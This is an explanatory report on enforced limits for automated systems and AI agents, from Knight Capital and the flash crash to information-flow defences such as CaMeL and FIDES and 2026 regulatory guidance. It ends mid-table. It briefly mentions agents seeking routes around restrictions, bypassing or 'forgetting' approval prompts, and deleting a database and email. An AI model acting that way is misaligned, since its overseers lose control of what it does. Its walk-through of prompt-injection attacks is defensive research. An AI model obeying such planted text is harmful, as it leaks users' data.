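Knight's unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so the account would have passed its $2 million limit within the first second. Even a breaker set at $200 million would have tripped in under a minute and a half. If losses grew in step with the positions, Knight would have lost about $14 million by then. As with the fast fault in the refund example, the exact threshold mattered much less than having a breaker that could stop the orders.

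The firm knew how to build such a control. One of its trading groups already had strategies that shut down automatically when their losses passed a limit. Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether its other systems could send wrong orders.

### The rule Knight broke

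US brokers were already legally required to have automatic limits. The SEC had adopted Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, in November 2010, and it began to apply in July 2011.

The rule was aimed mainly at an arrangement in which brokers let customers trade on an exchange under the broker's identity. With "naked" access, the orders went straight to the exchange without any checks by the broker. Some brokers relied on customers' assurances that they had their own controls. In *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the SEC calculated that a faulty program sending 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, could send 120,000 orders worth $720 million if it took someone two minutes to notice. This is the loss formula from earlier, except that it gives the value of the orders, not the money lost on them.

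Under the text in the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), a broker's controls must be reasonably designed to:

- reject orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset total of credit or capital;
- reject orders with an abnormal price or size, whether one at a time or over a short period;
- reject orders that look like duplicates.

These checks must run before an order reaches the market, and the financial ones must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". The customer's trading program therefore can't loosen them, which meets Anderson's tamper-proof requirement. The broker must also review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

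Knight's compliance department had concluded that the firm met the rule without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight's chief executive signed a certificate in March 2012, less than five months before the failure. The rule itself was only an instruction to Knight. Knight agreed to pay $12 million, far less than its trading loss, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

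Brokers can also technically comply by setting limits that do little. FINRA, which supervises US brokers, lists unreasonable thresholds and reliance on vendors' tools that the broker doesn't understand among the problems in its *Market Access Rule* guidance. FINRA also expects brokers who change a limit temporarily to restore it afterward, and payment agents need the same safeguard.

### The flash crash and the five-second pause

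Limits at each broker can't stop a crash in which every program stays within its own limits. On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered in about 36 minutes. The official report is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes the report's account of the crash at length.

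At 2:32 pm a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The company's program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price, so it sold faster as trading got heavier, and trading got much heavier as prices fell. High-speed trading firms bought at first, then began selling too. The E-mini lost 5.1% in 13 minutes, and by 2:45:28 offers to buy had fallen to less than 1% of their level that morning.

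At that moment an automatic mechanism at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. IFM (2011), an education body for the futures industry, explains that the mechanism guards against chains of stop-loss orders. A stop-loss order is a standing instruction to sell if the price drops to a certain level, and one such sale can push the price down far enough to set off the next.

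According to the official report, the pause was meant to prevent "a cascade of further price declines". The report records that prices stabilised when trading resumed at 2:45:33 and that the E-mini began to recover shortly afterwards. It rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes. CME Group, the exchange's owner, went further in its *Statement on the Joint CFTC/SEC Report* (2010), claiming that the pause let traders enter, change or cancel orders, and that this ultimately led to the rally that restored the market.

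The timing strongly suggests that the pause helped, but nobody can know how the price would have moved without it. CME Group also had an interest in crediting its own mechanism. Kirilenko and colleagues, who had no such interest, recommend more use of short automatic pauses followed by a coordinated reopening. They reason that a pause makes traders stop racing one another and submit their offers together.

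The pause covered only one market, and individual shares kept falling after futures prices had begun to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00 pm, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Euromoney's *CFTC and SEC review the flash crash* described an early theory that the New York Stock Exchange had made things worse by slowing its own trading while other exchanges carried on. The final report did not treat this as a dominant factor, but regulators later made halts apply everywhere at once.

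### Price bands on single stocks

In June 2010 the SEC approved the first version of a rule requiring every US exchange to stop trading a stock for five minutes if its price had moved 10% in the previous five, as CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reported. The halt came after the damage, because the price had to move 10% to trigger it.

The exchanges then designed a replacement called Limit Up-Limit Down, which refuses extreme trades before they take place. The SEC approved it as a trial in 2012 and made it permanent in its *Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2019). According to the LULD Plan website, it works like this for a large company's stock trading at around $25:

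1. A central data processor calculates the average price of trades over the last five minutes, here $25.
2. It sets a band of 5% on either side, from $23.75 to $26.25. Smaller companies' stocks get a 10% band, and stocks at $3 or less get wider ones.
3. Exchanges refuse trades outside the band.
4. If the lowest offer to sell drops to $23.75, a 15-second clock starts. If traders take up or cancel all the offers at that price in time, trading continues.
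5. Otherwise the stock's main exchange declares a five-minute pause on all exchanges, which it can extend by another five.

The price band prevents a single mistaken order from making a stock fall a long way at once, but the stock can still fall that far gradually because the band moves with the average price.

The 15-second wait filters out many false alarms. According to the LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026), stocks reached the edge of their bands 97,195 times in 2025, and exchanges declared 10,763 pauses, or about one for every nine times. That is about 43 pauses a day among more than 10,000 securities. The count doesn't show how many pauses were useful, since a stock may also fall 10% because the company announced bad results.

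A separate breaker covers the whole market. It halts all trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%, according to Webull's *What are Circuit Breakers*. At 20% it closes the market for the day. The 7% and 13% halts don't apply in the last 35 minutes of trading. Exchanges test this breaker together every year, and MIAX's *Market Wide Circuit Breaker Testing and Member Designation Standards* (2026) reminds certain members that they must take part. A company could similarly test its agents' breakers by sending a burst of dummy refunds.

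### Do halts calm a market?

In May 2026 the exchanges proposed extending price bands to overnight trading. Their case, published in the SEC's *Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), cites trial-period data and studies by the exchanges and SEC economists, which found that the daytime bands had reduced volatility. Some of this effect is automatic, because a rule against trades far from the recent price will reduce recorded price swings even if traders are as nervous as before.

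The main argument against halts is that they can hasten the selling they are meant to prevent. A trader who fears being stuck with falling shares has a reason to sell before the halt begins, which pushes the price towards the threshold. Economists call this the magnet effect. The usual example is China, which in January 2016 introduced a breaker that paused trading for 15 minutes when the main index moved 5% and closed the market for the day at 7%. The breaker closed the market early on two of its first four trading days, and the authorities then suspended it. Prices might have fallen as far without it, but the thresholds were so close together that anyone who wanted to sell after the first halt had good reason to hurry.

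Halts can also keep a price wrong for longer. The exchanges concede that overnight bands could inhibit "price discovery", the process by which trading moves a price to reflect new information, but they argue that protection against erroneous trades justifies this drawback when few people are trading. Under their proposal, a stock halted overnight would stay halted until the session ended, and exchanges would reject new orders for it. The five-second pause of 2010, by contrast, gave traders time to change their orders and buyers time to return.

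There is therefore a reasonable case for short pauses with an orderly restart, and a weaker one for long closures at a threshold everyone can see coming. The magnet effect matters much less for a single faulty agent. A refund agent stuck in a loop gains nothing by rushing to act before its circuit breaker trips, although an agent that trades for profit might.

### AI agents that trade

In her June 2026 speech at a European Central Bank forum, Breeden said that trading firms still use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but warned that this could change quickly. She is concerned that many agents could react in the same way to the same event and make a market fall worse. Regulators would then need to know whether each firm uses its own model competently, and also whether the financial system can "observe and contain" what the agents do together.

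Breeden suggested exploring safeguards similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, which would limit or stop trading market-wide if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She added that existing rules did not anticipate autonomous agents. The SEC's 2010 example of a program sending 1,000 orders a second illustrates her doubt that a person can stay in the loop for every action. Such a program would send 16,000 orders in the 16 seconds that one approval might take. Three months after Breeden's speech, Andrew Bailey, the Bank of England's governor, called for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*).

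A market-wide halt triggered by prices stops everyone, so the exchange doesn't need to know who is using AI. A kill switch for one faulty model would have to pick out that model's orders, but the identifier on an order belongs to a broker, which may send orders from many models and people. Switching off a large group of agents could also do harm if they were doing much of the buying. The flash crash reached its worst point when buyers had almost vanished.

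No one yet knows how alike AI traders would behave. *Project Logos*, a collaboration between the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank, will study this by putting language models in charge of investment portfolios in a simulated market and comparing them with managers that follow fixed rules. The researchers want to see how the models interpret information and respond to constraints, and what makes their decisions converge. The BIS's project outline also lists effects under stress and ways of changing the agents' behaviour. These were still plans in June 2026, so for now the case for a special circuit breaker for AI traders rests on reasoning and on the history of older trading programs.

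### Stopping agents outside trading

Knight's router resembled a faulty AI agent in that it had valid access, acted faster than people could follow, and failed to track what it had already done. The lessons apply almost directly to agents that make payments or refunds, because each action has an amount, a payee and a time, and passes through a provider that can count it and refuse it.

Most agent actions are harder to measure than stock trades. A stock order specifies what to trade and how much, and the market price is a shared warning sign. Five hundred emails might be a newsletter or a leak of customer records, and a circuit breaker that counts messages would treat both the same. A company can still count some things that tend to increase when an agent malfunctions, such as deleted records, refused requests, new recipients, or actions taken per customer request. It would have to set the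 thresholds from its own agents' history, which is short.

A breaker also reacts only after several actions, so it could not have stopped the single request that deleted PocketOS's database. But Knight lost so much because it made millions of trades, and stopping after the first thousand would have saved nearly all the money.

Stopping is usually safer in a market than in the middle of an agent's task. If an exchange rejects an order, the customer still has the same shares and money, though the price may move in the meantime. An agent that stops halfway through swapping a customer's item for another may have charged the card without saving the new order. A circuit breaker for such an agent should refuse new jobs at once, then let an ordinary program finish or reverse the job in progress. A hospital might need a person ready to take over before it could safely switch off its scheduling agent.

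The services an agent uses also lack the coordination that lets stock exchanges all pause a stock together. One agent may use a bank, an email provider and a cloud host in the same minute, and if the bank blocks it, the other two will normally keep accepting its requests. The company running the agent can close this gap only if it can withdraw all the agent's credentials at once, which requires an up-to-date list of them.

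## What can enforced limits not prevent?

Enforced limits would not prevent all harm even if a company could withdraw all of an agent's credentials at once. Watching an agent and stopping it cannot enforce every rule, however good the engineering. An enforceable rule can also fail in practice because it allows something it should forbid, doesn't cover every route to a forbidden action, or is stored where someone can change it.

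### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) examines monitors that follow a program step by step and halt it when the next step would break a rule. Most policy checks, spending caps and circuit breakers work roughly this way. Such a monitor has only a record of the current run so far, with no information about what the program will do later or what it would have done with different data.

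Schneider proved that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, in the technical sense of rules that some bad thing never happens. Any violation of such a rule occurs at a definite step, and nothing afterwards can undo it.

For example, a monitor needs only two states to enforce the rule "send no messages after reading a file". It starts in "no file read" and allows everything. When the program reads a file, the monitor switches to "file read" and blocks every later attempt to send a message.

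A monitor that works by halting programs can't enforce the rule "every customer who pays receives the service". However long a customer has waited, the seller may still deliver, so the monitor never sees the rule broken. Halting the seller's program would only guarantee that the customer gets nothing. A deadline would make the violation visible, but Schneider points out that a monitor can't enforce time limits by halting a program, because time keeps passing after the program stops.

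Another unenforceable rule is "no outsider learns anything about the company's bank balance". Suppose an agent tells a supplier, "Friday is fine." If the agent would have written this regardless of the balance, the supplier learns nothing about it. If the agent offers Friday only when the balance is above $10,000, the message reveals that the balance is above that amount. The record of the run is the same in both cases, so checking it can't show whether the agent broke the rule.

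A monitor can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as a ban on all messages once the agent has read the balance. This prevents the leak but also blocks harmless messages. A rule that forbids every action would be completely safe, but it would make the agent useless.

*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) studies monitors that can also suppress an action without halting the program, or insert an action of their own. These monitors can enforce some rules that are not safety properties. For example, a monitor could hold a customer's payment until the seller delivers, so that nobody pays for a service they never receive. But the monitor has to control the payment, and the seller has to agree to deliver before being paid.

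### Permitted actions that are still wrong

An enforced limit checks an action against a rule, and the rule at best approximates what the user wants. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the AgentDojo test tasks. A user asked a banking agent to change the account password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent picked out a large payment and changed the password without reading what the payment was for, though it could just as well have been rent. The policy check correctly allowed the change because the user had authorised it and no outside text had influenced the agent.

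Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the rule of thumb that a model's mistake or an attacker's planted instruction can make an agent do anything it can do at a user's request. Palumbo and colleagues' system checks each tool call against written rules, but their guarantee excludes unsafe actions that the rules permit.

A limit can restrict the loss from a mistake without detecting the mistake. For example, a monthly cap on payments to each supplier limits how much a company loses when an agent pays the wrong one. If the same mistake keeps happening, the company may be able to write a rule against it, such as requiring a delivery record before the agent pays an invoice. Such a rule works only if the fact it depends on is recorded. Otherwise, the company has to accept losses up to the limit or have a person make the decision.

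A cap doesn't help when a single permitted action does all the harm, such as sending a patient's file to the wrong doctor.

### Permitted actions that combine into harm

Suppose a shop's agent can read customer records and send email. It needs both permissions to answer customers, but together they let it leak every record. Schneider's rule against sending after reading would prevent the leak but also stop the agent from answering customers.

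Information-flow tracking is more precise because it follows the data. Microsoft describes three steps, which would work like this in the shop:

1. Label the data. A label states who may read the data and whether it came from a trusted source. Anna's order record might be readable by {staff, Anna}.
2. Carry the labels forward. Anything the agent makes from labelled data gets the strictest combination of the labels. A summary of Anna's and Ben's records is readable only by people who could read both: {staff, Anna} ∩ {staff, Ben} = {staff}. If one source is untrusted, so is the result.
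3. Check the labels before each action. The agent may email Anna her own record, but not the summary.

Two rules provide most of the protection. The first is that untrusted data must not influence consequential actions such as payments, which protects against planted instructions. The second is that private data may go only to people allowed to read it, which prevents leaks even when there is no attacker. In Microsoft's example, Alex asks an agent to answer his email. Priya has sent him the quarterly sales figures, and Marco, who isn't cleared to see them, has asked about them. Once the agent has read both emails, only Alex may read its reply, so it can't answer Marco without Alex's approval.

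Language models make step 2 difficult. A model mixes everything it reads, so the system has to assume that every input influenced every output. After the agent reads one web page, all its later decisions count as untrusted and it can no longer take consequential actions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the general problem label explosion, in which every piece of data ends up with every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything.

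### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, avoids much of this by keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans the task. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, illustrate it with a plan to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and send him a message about a meeting:

1. A planning model receives the user's request and writes a short program: read the channel, extract Bob's address, send the message.
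2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It reads the channel and stores the messages without showing them to the planning model.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the messages and returns an address.
4. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the address's label against the rules.

Text planted in the channel can't add a step, because the plan already exists. It can still cause the second model to return an attacker's address, so the label check is essential. A rule against untrusted recipients would block that address, but it would also block Bob's real address, which came from the same channel, unless the user confirmed it or the company kept a trusted address book.

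CaMeL stops attacks well but completes fewer tasks than SecureClaw or Progent. When *SecureClaw* (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo, none of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw and Progent, which writes rules for each task, completed 59 each. CaMeL's score may be unfairly low, because SecureClaw's developers adapted its code to fit their test and were comparing it with their own product.

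CaMeL lowers agents' success rate less when the models are stronger. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, used a benchmark of professional tasks in which one agent delegates work to four others. Running CaMeL on each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Part of the difficulty is that the planning model has to write code to handle a tool's output before any output exists, so the researchers had to add descriptions of what each tool returns.

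They also found that CaMeL's protection can fail when agents pass work to one another. In their demonstration, a coordinating agent obtained job applicants' details from a database agent and asked a third agent to send a colleague a summary. The first two agents handled text planted in the database as data, but the third received it as part of its instructions. Although every agent followed CaMeL's rules, the third also emailed the details to an outsider.

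The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately, and the interpreter blocks any tool's output from being put into an instruction. On a version of AgentDojo that divides each task among several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without protection, 0.2% of the time with CaMeL on each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. On the professional tasks, multi-CaMeL lowered the task success rate by a further 3.2 percentage points.

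Writing the plan in advance also lets CaMeLoT check rules that Schneider's monitors can't enforce. CaMeLoT examines every route through the plan before the agent runs any of it, so it can test whether each incident ticket the agent opens is eventually closed. This rule has the same form as "every customer who pays receives the service". If a route breaks the rule, the planning model gets that route as an example and tries to repair the plan. The check shows that the plan includes the closing step, but that step may still fail when the agent runs it. CaMeLoT also simplifies loops, so it rejects some safe plans.

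Planning everything in advance is harder when the agent operates a whole computer. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), plans for such tasks averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 tool calls and 4 branches for the AgentDojo benchmark.

### FIDES and its successor

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues developed at Microsoft, lets the agent plan as it goes. It hides untrusted results from the planning model, but the model can open them. Once it does, FIDES treats its decisions as untrusted and blocks consequential actions.

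The planning model can also use information from hidden text without being shown the text. Suppose a user asks the agent to check three emails and add any requested meeting to the calendar. An isolated model processes the emails and outputs only yes or no to indicate whether they contain a meeting request. That output can hardly carry an attacker's instructions, so the rules can still allow the agent to create the event. The isolated model then fills in the date and guests. An attacker might still get a fake meeting into the calendar, but could not use the email to make the agent do anything else.

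In Costa and colleagues' AgentDojo tests with GPT-4o, attacks succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent and never against FIDES with its rules enforced. But FIDES completed far fewer tasks, between 41% and 59% depending on the type of task, compared with 70% to 99% for the ordinary agent.

In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), also at Microsoft, argue that such comparisons are unfair because many real agents ask a person before each consequential action. They built Prudentia, a version of FIDES that gives the planning model the labels and rules so that it can avoid steps the system would refuse. They then counted how many approvals each agent needed on AgentDojo with GPT-5:

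| Agent | Tasks completed with no approvals | Tasks completed with unlimited approvals | Approvals used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, asks before every consequential action | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52 |
| Ordinary agent with labels, asks only when a rule is broken | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7 |

Prudentia completed as many tasks without asking anyone for approval as the ordinary agent did with unlimited approvals. This is the best evidence so far that information-flow tracking doesn't have to make an agent less useful, although the system's own developers produced it, using a benchmark of simulated tasks. Prudentia also uses more computing. With GPT-4o, the only model with a cost estimate, it cost between 4 and 10 times as much per task as the ordinary agent with labels.

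Another 2026 system, ELBA, relaxes a different restriction by letting the model that reads untrusted text use tools, as long as the labels allow each call. In a comparison in *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), ELBA and CaMeL both resisted all 105 attacks in AgentDojo's tasks for the chat service Slack.

Tracking labels doesn't solve the problem of the supplier and the bank balance. FIDES stops an agent from copying private data into a message, but an outsider may still infer something about the data from what the agent does. Costa and colleagues rejected a stricter guarantee because it would in effect forbid any visible action after the agent had read something private. Labels also don't catch a model's own mistakes, and Kolluri and colleagues accept that their system can replace human approval only as a defence against attacks.

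### Routes the check does not cover

Schneider's rule against sending after reading works only if the monitor recognizes every way of sending. Schneider warned that a system may have many, "some obvious and others buried deep". An agent can send data by emailing it, commenting on a public page or saving a file to a shared folder. Microsoft notes that even a link in an agent's reply can carry data to another site, and suggests treating links to unapproved sites as public channels.

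Products that track information flow still have gaps of this type. Microsoft added FIDES as an experimental option in its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) says the framework treats a tool's data as trusted and public if a developer forgets to label the tool. If that tool reads salary files, the rule against sending private data will not stop the agent from posting them. This is the opposite of default deny, and Microsoft has asked developers whether it should make the default stricter. Microsoft's experimental version of FIDES for GitHub's command-line coding agent covers only selected tools from one server.

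Agents under test have sometimes sought routes around restrictions, so a gap can matter even when no attacker is involved.

Reducing the number of routes by which data can leave is more reliable than checking each one. If a sandbox blocks every network connection except one through a gateway, a tool that the developers overlooked will fail to connect. The gateway then has to detect private data in whatever passes through it, which is harder than blocking an address. It also cannot control data once an approved service has received it. If the agent puts customer records in an online spreadsheet, that service's sharing settings determine who can read them.

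### Who can change the limits

Anyone who can change a limit can remove it, which is why Anderson required a monitor to be tamper-proof. Schneider applies this requirement to the monitor's record of past events as well as its rules. Palumbo and colleagues likewise exclude from their guarantee any policy that lets an agent modify the policy.

A company can accidentally let an agent change its own limits, for example by letting a coding agent edit a project folder that contains the agent's permissions file. Someone has to check where that file is stored and who or what can edit it, because the list of permissions alone would not reveal the problem.

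A user can also loosen a limit without realising how much it will allow. Prudentia can ask the user to "endorse" an untrusted email, which relabels it as trusted. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email with ten jobs for the agent. Endorsing the email takes one decision instead of ten, but if the user overlooks a planted eleventh job, the agent can do that too without asking.

The company should keep the rules under a separate credential that no agent can reach, and require a second person to approve any change that loosens them. It can also apply tighter limits at once but delay looser ones for a day and notify everyone responsible, so that someone has time to spot a change made by mistake or under pressure. These measures can't entirely remove the risk of a harmful change, because someone has to be able to change the rules when they block urgent work, and an attacker may deceive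 that person or steal their credential.

### When limits are too tight

Overly strict limits also block legitimate work. Costa and colleagues added labels and rules to an ordinary agent without giving it FIDES's way of hiding untrusted text. Its success rate fell from 93.3% to 20.0% on Slack tasks and from 98.8% to 37.5% on banking tasks. The test included no attacks, so all the lost work was legitimate. The rules did not lower the success rate on travel tasks, because most of the tools involved could safely run after the agent had read untrusted text.

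People who keep running into refusals tend to switch the protection off, as many Claude Code users did with approval prompts. As a result, a looser limit can prevent more harm than a strict one. For example, if all users face the same risks, a strict limit that stops 95% of harmful actions prevents 57% of the harm if 40% of users disable it. A looser limit that stops 80% prevents 76% of the harm if only 5% disable it.

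Developers can configure Microsoft's framework to ask for approval instead of refusing an action. This lets work continue, but brings back approval fatigue if the rules are often wrong. Microsoft also suggests that developers can leave FIDES out of a prototype and add it later, but a successful prototype may go into daily use before anyone adds it.

A company can find many of the bad rules before they take effect. The guidance that Help Net Security summarised recommends recording at least 30 days of an agent's normal activity before tuning the rules that detect misuse. The company could run its proposed limits against the same record and count how many legitimate actions they would have refused. If a rule would have blocked 50 ordinary refunds and no bad ones, the company can fix it.

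A company can prevent users from switching off limits on the most dangerous actions, such as deleting a live database. It then needs a quick way to grant narrow exceptions, or staff with urgent work may turn to a personal agent that the company doesn't control.

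## What do regulators ask for, and what do firms deploy?

Companies mostly decide for themselves how strict to make an agent's limits and who may grant exceptions. In 2026, regulators and security agencies published a lot of guidance on these choices, very little of it binding. Most of it favours having systems enforce the limits and a person approve only the riskiest actions.

### Binding rules and advice

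The American Market Access Rule, which makes brokers check orders automatically before they reach an exchange, is still the clearest example of a law requiring enforced limits on fast software. None of the 2026 texts requires such limits for agents that pay invoices or change databases.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is binding, but it covers only AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as credit-scoring systems. An agent that pays a company's suppliers would probably not count. The people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand its limitations, disregard its output and halt it with a stop button or something similar, but they don't generally have to approve each action. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI built into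 regulated products.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) mainly applies rules it already had. These include the Consumer Duty, which requires financial firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm, and the senior managers regime, which holds bosses responsible for wrongdoing. Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) reports that Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, said both would apply to agents. The FCA's October 2026 paper on good and poor practice creates no new regulatory expectations, according to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026). In November the FCA followed it with guidance for companies that plan to offer agents in financial services.

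Most of the official texts are only advice:

| Text | Force | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Law, with the start postponed | People who can understand, override and stop a high-risk system |
| FCA guidance, November 2026 | Guidance on existing rules | Controls that manage risks in real time, and managers who answer for them |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI, first issued in January 2026 | Advice | Enforced limits where possible, and approval of high-stakes or irreversible actions |
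| Guidance from six cybersecurity agencies, May 2026 | Advice | Narrow access, strong identity checks, several layers of defence, and oversight |
| Singapore's safeguards for agents in finance, July 2026 | Industry model | A check before every action, which can refer the action to a person |
| Financial Stability Board guidance, October 2026 | Advice | Approval at set triggers, and more human oversight of higher-risk uses |

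The six agencies come from the US, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand. Their announcement, published by the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026), emphasises access most. It says organisations should not give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, has also proposed firmer guidelines. *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management* (2025) would set out what MAS supervisors expect of every financial institution. It covers agents only as one kind of AI among many.

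### Agents too fast for their supervisors

Singapore's general framework is the most explicit about speed. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from IMDA, the country's media and telecoms regulator, warns that agents decide so quickly that oversight may not catch an unauthorised action before it causes harm. IMDA doesn't think constant human approval solves this, because reviewers tire of alerts and come to trust a system that has usually been right.

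It recommends limits that don't depend on the model where possible. If an agent shouldn't use a tool, the company should make the tool impossible to call, rather than prompt the agent not to use it. Where only a prompt or another model can apply the limit, the company should add monitoring or human review.

MAS also focuses on speed. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* (2026) explains that financial institutions need real-time safeguards because agents increasingly work at a pace "beyond practical human intervention". The Paypers reports that the FCA is mainly concerned about agents that move money, arrange borrowing or make investments at speed and scale. The FCA expects firms to understand which controls they need to manage the risks in real time, but lets them choose the controls.

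Article 14 doesn't mention speed. A stop button helps only if someone can reach it in time, so it wouldn't have helped PocketOS, which lost its database in nine seconds.

A requirement for human approval can be an enforced limit or only an instruction to the agent. In a case study on OpenClaw, the program that deleted Summer Yue's email, IMDA advises companies to enforce approval through system-level controls where they can, because an agent may bypass a prompt or "forget" it, as Yue believes hers did. IMDA also recommends that the approval step fail closed, refusing an action when nobody is available to approve it.

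IMDA is less clear about where approval should begin. Its examples of irreversible actions include sending communications and making payments. Taken literally, that would require someone to approve every $40 refund and every email from the shop's customer-service agent. Elsewhere, IMDA gives the example of requiring approval only for payments above a preset amount. This is more workable, but each company has to choose the amount.

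### How Singapore's check for finance works

The MAS framework, Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), puts a policy check between an agent's decision and its execution. MAS wrote it with banks and technology companies. Suppose a company's agent wants its bank to pay a supplier $30,000. The company allows payments of up to $50,000 to listed suppliers, and the bank wants a person to look at any payment to an account number that has recently changed. This supplier's number changed last week. A check built on SAFR would go roughly like this:

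1. The proposed payment goes into a structured record, with the agent's reason for making it and the supporting evidence.
2. The system compares the agent with a register of known agents, and goes no further if it can't find a match.
3. It retrieves the rules that apply, which may come from the law, the bank's own policies or the customer's mandate.
4. A component called the disposition engine tests the payment against those rules. It can refuse the payment, send it to a person, carry it out, or carry it out and flag it for monitoring. Here it sends the payment to a person because of the new account number.
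5. The system writes the decision to a log that accepts new entries and reveals any tampering with old ones.

Carrying out an action and flagging it does not stop a mistake from going through, so this option suits only actions that the bank can reverse. As with any policy check, the bank should rely on its own records of the account number, not on the agent's stated reason.

Fintech News Singapore describes two ways to install SAFR. In one, the agent produces the record itself before each action. In the other, a gateway intercepts the agent's outgoing calls. The gateway is safer because an agent that submits its own actions for checking may fail to submit one, which would break Anderson's requirement that the check always run. The gateway meets this requirement only if the agent has no other route to the bank.

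MAS has since released an open-source version of SAFR for companies to experiment with (Tan, 2026, *MAS flags risks of using AI agents in digital-asset trading*). But banks don't have to use it. SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, and it doesn't indicate what future guidance will contain (Baker McKenzie, 2026).

### More approval or less?

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, moved towards more human involvement during 2026. After consulting on a June draft, it called for more intensive human oversight of higher-risk uses and for clear, risk-based triggers that make an agent seek approval, according to Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). It also dropped a suggestion that firms treat AI as "synthetic employees", and warned instead that agents don't reason like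 humans and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. This warning is a good argument for requiring approval, because a firm can't write rules against misinterpretations it can't foresee.

Hong Kong's securities regulator wants controls to match an application's permissions and possible impact, but says this doesn't require a person to approve every output or action, according to HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業* (2026). In the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), several participating firms wanted risk management to rely more on testing, monitoring and guardrails, since agents make it harder to keep a person in the loop. Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor, also doubts that a person can approve every action.

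The two positions are closer than they seem. The Financial Stability Board asks for human approval only at certain triggers, and the Hong Kong regulator doesn't rule approval out. Neither specifies how many actions should need a person's approval.

Suppose a bank's agents make 100,000 payments a day and a reviewer spends 16 seconds on each request, the median for ordinary prompts in Hossain and colleagues' experiment.

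| Payments that need approval | Requests a day | Reviewing time a day | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100,000 | 444 hours | 56 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 44 hours | 6 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 4.4 hours | About half of one |

More informative prompts would help reviewers catch more, but would roughly double the reviewing time.

Having people review every request is clearly impractical here, but reviewing 1% takes little work. The value of that review depends on how the bank picks the 1%, because people seem to miss more harmful requests when nearly all the others are harmless. A trigger such as "any payment over $10,000" will mostly send reviewers legitimate payments, and they will probably learn to approve them without checking. A trigger that combines several warning signs, such as a large payment to a new account at an odd hour, would send them fewer requests, and a larger share of those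 would deserve refusal.

IMDA suggests auditing reviewers by how often they overrule the agent and how quickly they answer, but neither figure proves much on its own. A bank could learn more by occasionally inserting a dummy request that reviewers should reject, as Anthropic did with its paid testers, and counting how many do.

Wei You Pan of MongoDB writes in The Business Times that companies still change the rules for AI agents at human speed, even though the agents act at machine speed. When Pan asked a senior banker whether a bank could adjust an agent's mandate immediately as circumstances changed, the banker called the question difficult and said it needed more analysis.

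### What financial firms have deployed

Few financial firms yet give agents enough freedom to test any of this. The Bank of England and the FCA published their fourth survey on AI on 26 October 2026. They received 196 replies, and 105 firms completed the full survey, with its questions about agents. Of these, 80% had deployed agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the figures for what the agents may do, shown here with the approximate number of firms:

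| What the agents do | Share of firms | Number of firms |
|---|---|---|
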